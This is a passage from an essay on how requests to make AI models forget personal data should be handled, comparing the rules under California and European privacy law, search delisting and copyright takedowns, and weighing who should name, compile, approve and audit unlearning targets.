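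### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) also gives people a right to deletion, and a 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. But the right covers only information that a business collected from the person, and the Act excludes much publicly available information, including lawful government records. A man whose story reached the model through court records and news sites would have a much weaker claim in California than in Europe, though his claim would be stronger if he had typed the story into a chatbot himself.

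California's regulations are more specific about verifying identity. If the requester has no account, the business must match details they supply with details it already holds. Two matching details can be enough for less sensitive data, but more sensitive data may require three and a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. The standard also depends on how much harm a wrongful deletion would cause, so deleting family photographs may call for a stricter check than deleting browsing history. If the business can't verify the requester, it can refuse to delete.

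Checking a requester's details against existing records suits a shop that has a customer's postcode and order history. A company that scraped the web may have nothing reliable to compare with what the requester sends. It might hold the requester's address only because a website published it, and anyone else could have read it there.

### What providers ask for

OpenAI's form, described earlier, asks for proof of identity and links to the chats at issue. Asking for the chats fits CNIL's guidance, but asking every requester for identity documents goes further than CNIL's rule about reasonable doubt. A provider could reply that it always has reason to doubt the identity of a stranger who has no account.

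*Wired* reported in October 2023 that when artists used Meta's form to ask for their data to be removed from AI training, Meta replied that it couldn't process the request until they showed that their personal information appeared in its AI's responses.

This protects a provider from having to act on claims it can't test, but it also shuts out some people whose information the model does leak. If one answer in twenty reveals the man's address and he asks the chatbot five times, the chance that he never sees it is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. He would then have no chat to link to, while other users would still sometimes see the address. A provider could avoid this by accepting a name and a reason for concern, then running its own tests on the model.

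### Requests from impostors

In *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur and Casey Knerr showed how easily someone can misuse a privacy request. With Knerr's consent, Pavur wrote to more than 150 organisations in her name and asked for a copy of her data. Of the 83 that held data about her, 24% sent it without properly verifying who was asking. Another 16% asked for identification that would have been easy to forge, and 39% asked for strong proof. The data he obtained included her US Social Security number and account passwords.

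The experiment involved only one target, and organisations may have become more careful since then. But the attack took little skill, and about 3% of the organisations misread the request and said they had deleted her data. An impostor can therefore have someone else's records deleted, even without intending to. He could use the same approach to make a model forget a rival's biography, or to obtain the file of outputs that the provider compiled about the victim.

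Stronger checks reduce this risk but create another collection of passports and driving licences that someone could steal. A passport also doesn't prove that a web page about a John Smith is about the John Smith who sent the request. The provider still needs something that connects him to the page, such as a date of birth or a case number.

### Search results and copyright notices

In its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, the EU's highest court created a right to have search results delisted. The claimant names the links that should no longer appear in searches for his name, and the search engine weighs his privacy against the public's interest in finding them. The pages stay online. In a 2022 case against Google (*TU and RE*), the court added that someone who says a page is false must supply the evidence that can reasonably be expected of him, but the search engine doesn't have to investigate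 the facts.

This is a reasonable model for naming a target. Claimants point to existing material, so they can't slip in fabricated examples, and the company considers each link separately. However, *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram et al., 2019) examined 3.2 million links that people had asked Google to delist and found that 1,000 requesters had generated 16% of the requests. Professional representatives such as law firms may explain much of this concentration.

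Delisting is also much easier to undo than a model update. If Google removes the wrong link, it can restore the link the same day, and no other search result will have changed. A mistaken update can damage unrelated knowledge that nobody thinks to check.

US copyright law gives the claimant more power. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a rights holder sends a notice that identifies the work and the copy. A website that removes the copy promptly is protected from liability, so it has good reason to comply without checking the claim closely. The sender must declare under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the owner, and they are liable for knowingly false claims. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice to have it restored.

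These safeguards haven't prevented a large number of bad notices. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample of mostly automated requests, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that clearly didn't match the work named in the request, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. Many of these were probably automated mistakes and not fraud, but they would have had the same effect as fraud on the people whose pages disappeared.

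An unlearning provider currently has the opposite incentive, because each removal costs money and may harm its product. A law that protected providers from liability whenever they unlearned what a requester submitted could change that by giving them a reason to accept doubtful lists. There would be no equivalent of the person who posted the video to object, since a newspaper, for example, would probably never find out that a model had forgotten its article.

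### Four separate powers

An unlearning request involves at least four decisions. Someone names the target, such as the man's address and his lawsuit. Someone compiles the examples the provider will use to change the model. Someone approves the scope, for instance by deciding that the novel he published should stay. Finally, someone checks the result. The table compares who could make each decision.

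| Power | Holder | Knowledge | Incentive | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the target | Requester | Knows what causes harm | To have it removed | Naming a rival, or hiding misconduct |
| | Provider | Knows what the model outputs | To have few targets | Accepting only cheap ones |
| | Auditor | Knows little about the person | To find problems worth its fee | Inventing work |
| | Regulator or court | Knows the cases people bring | To enforce the law | Official censorship |
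| Compiling examples | Requester | Has own papers but no view of the corpus | To leave nothing out | Adding altered text or other people's records |
| | Provider | Can search the corpus and question the model | To keep the list short | Omitting awkward documents |
| | Auditor | Sees what the provider shows it | To protect its reputation | Copying or leaking the file |
| | Regulator or court | Sees evidence from both sides | To close the case | Demanding more data than necessary |
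| Approving the scope | Requester | Knows own interests best | To make it broad | Removing fair criticism |
| | Provider | Knows the cost and side effects | To make it narrow | Overusing exceptions |
| | Auditor | Can estimate side effects | To keep its client | Siding with whoever pays |
| | Regulator or court | Knows the law and can hear other people | To reach a defensible decision | Bowing to political pressure |
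| Checking the result | Requester | Knows the facts but sees only outputs | To find every leak | Probing for other people's data |
| | Provider | Has both versions of the model | To pass | Choosing easy tests |
| | Auditor | Can compare versions if given access | To be thorough, if independent | Overlooking faults to keep a contract |
| | Regulator or court | Can order access but may lack expertise | To show that its orders work | Enforcing selectively |

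In Europe today, the requester names the target and the provider does almost everything else. Regulators and courts become involved mainly when someone complains. An organisation that refuses a request must tell the person that they can complain, but the EDPB found that some don't. Independent auditors have no regular role in individual requests.

Regulators couldn't approve every list. The EDPB's register of final decisions in cross-border European cases contains just over 500 on erasure, while Google alone receives tens of thousands of delisting requests a month. Courts are slower still, and are better suited to settling disputes and setting rules that providers can apply to many similar requests, such as a rule for when someone who was briefly in the news becomes a private person again.

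Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?* (2026), propose that US enforcers such as the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general choose between targeted unlearning and deletion of the whole model according to the seriousness of the harm or breach. They also suggest that providers use exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, because it leaves a record that an auditor can examine, and rely on lighter tools such as filters for everyday safety.

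### The case for requester control

The best argument for letting the requester write the list is that he can then hold the provider to it. If he submits ten facts and the provider removes six, the provider has to account for the other four. If he submits only a name, the provider can ask the model a few questions, find two facts, unlearn both and report complete success, and he might never learn that the provider could have found eight more.

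His distrust would be reasonable, given what Canadian and European regulators found about how organisations handle these requests. An AI company also has more to lose from complying than most organisations do, since thorough removal can make its product worse. Outsiders would find it hard to detect a superficial removal.

The requester also knows things that no search can establish. A street name may look harmless to the provider but tell the requester's violent former partner where to find him. He knows that a judgment was reversed on appeal, that the surgeon with his name is someone else, and that an old nickname will lead people to the information he wants forgotten. The right to erasure exists to protect him, so it seems odd to let the company that used his data without asking him decide which parts of it matter.

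### The case against it

The list affects people who had no say in it. The newspaper that reported the lawsuit, the other party and future clients may all have an interest in what the model can answer about it. EU law recognises these interests through its exceptions. It gives the man a right to ask for erasure of his own data, but not to choose the text on which a provider trains its model. If he could choose that text, so could any impostor who passed the identity check, and the text can carry a hidden signal or damage unrelated knowledge.

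Requester control also makes the person with the least information do the work and disclose more of their private life. Seven regulators in the European survey noted that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians were overrepresented among those asking for erasure. A process that expects hundreds of well-phrased examples would be harder for them than for companies and public figures who can pay someone to write the examples.

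Most of these objections apply to training on the requester's text or letting him set the scope alone, and are much weaker against letting him help check the result. He could give an auditor a few questions that the provider never sees, such as one that uses his old nickname, and the auditor could put them to the updated model. The provider couldn't prepare for those questions, and a false or malicious question would waste some of the auditor's time but couldn't change the weights. He would have to trust the auditor with the nickname, and someone would have to pay for the test.
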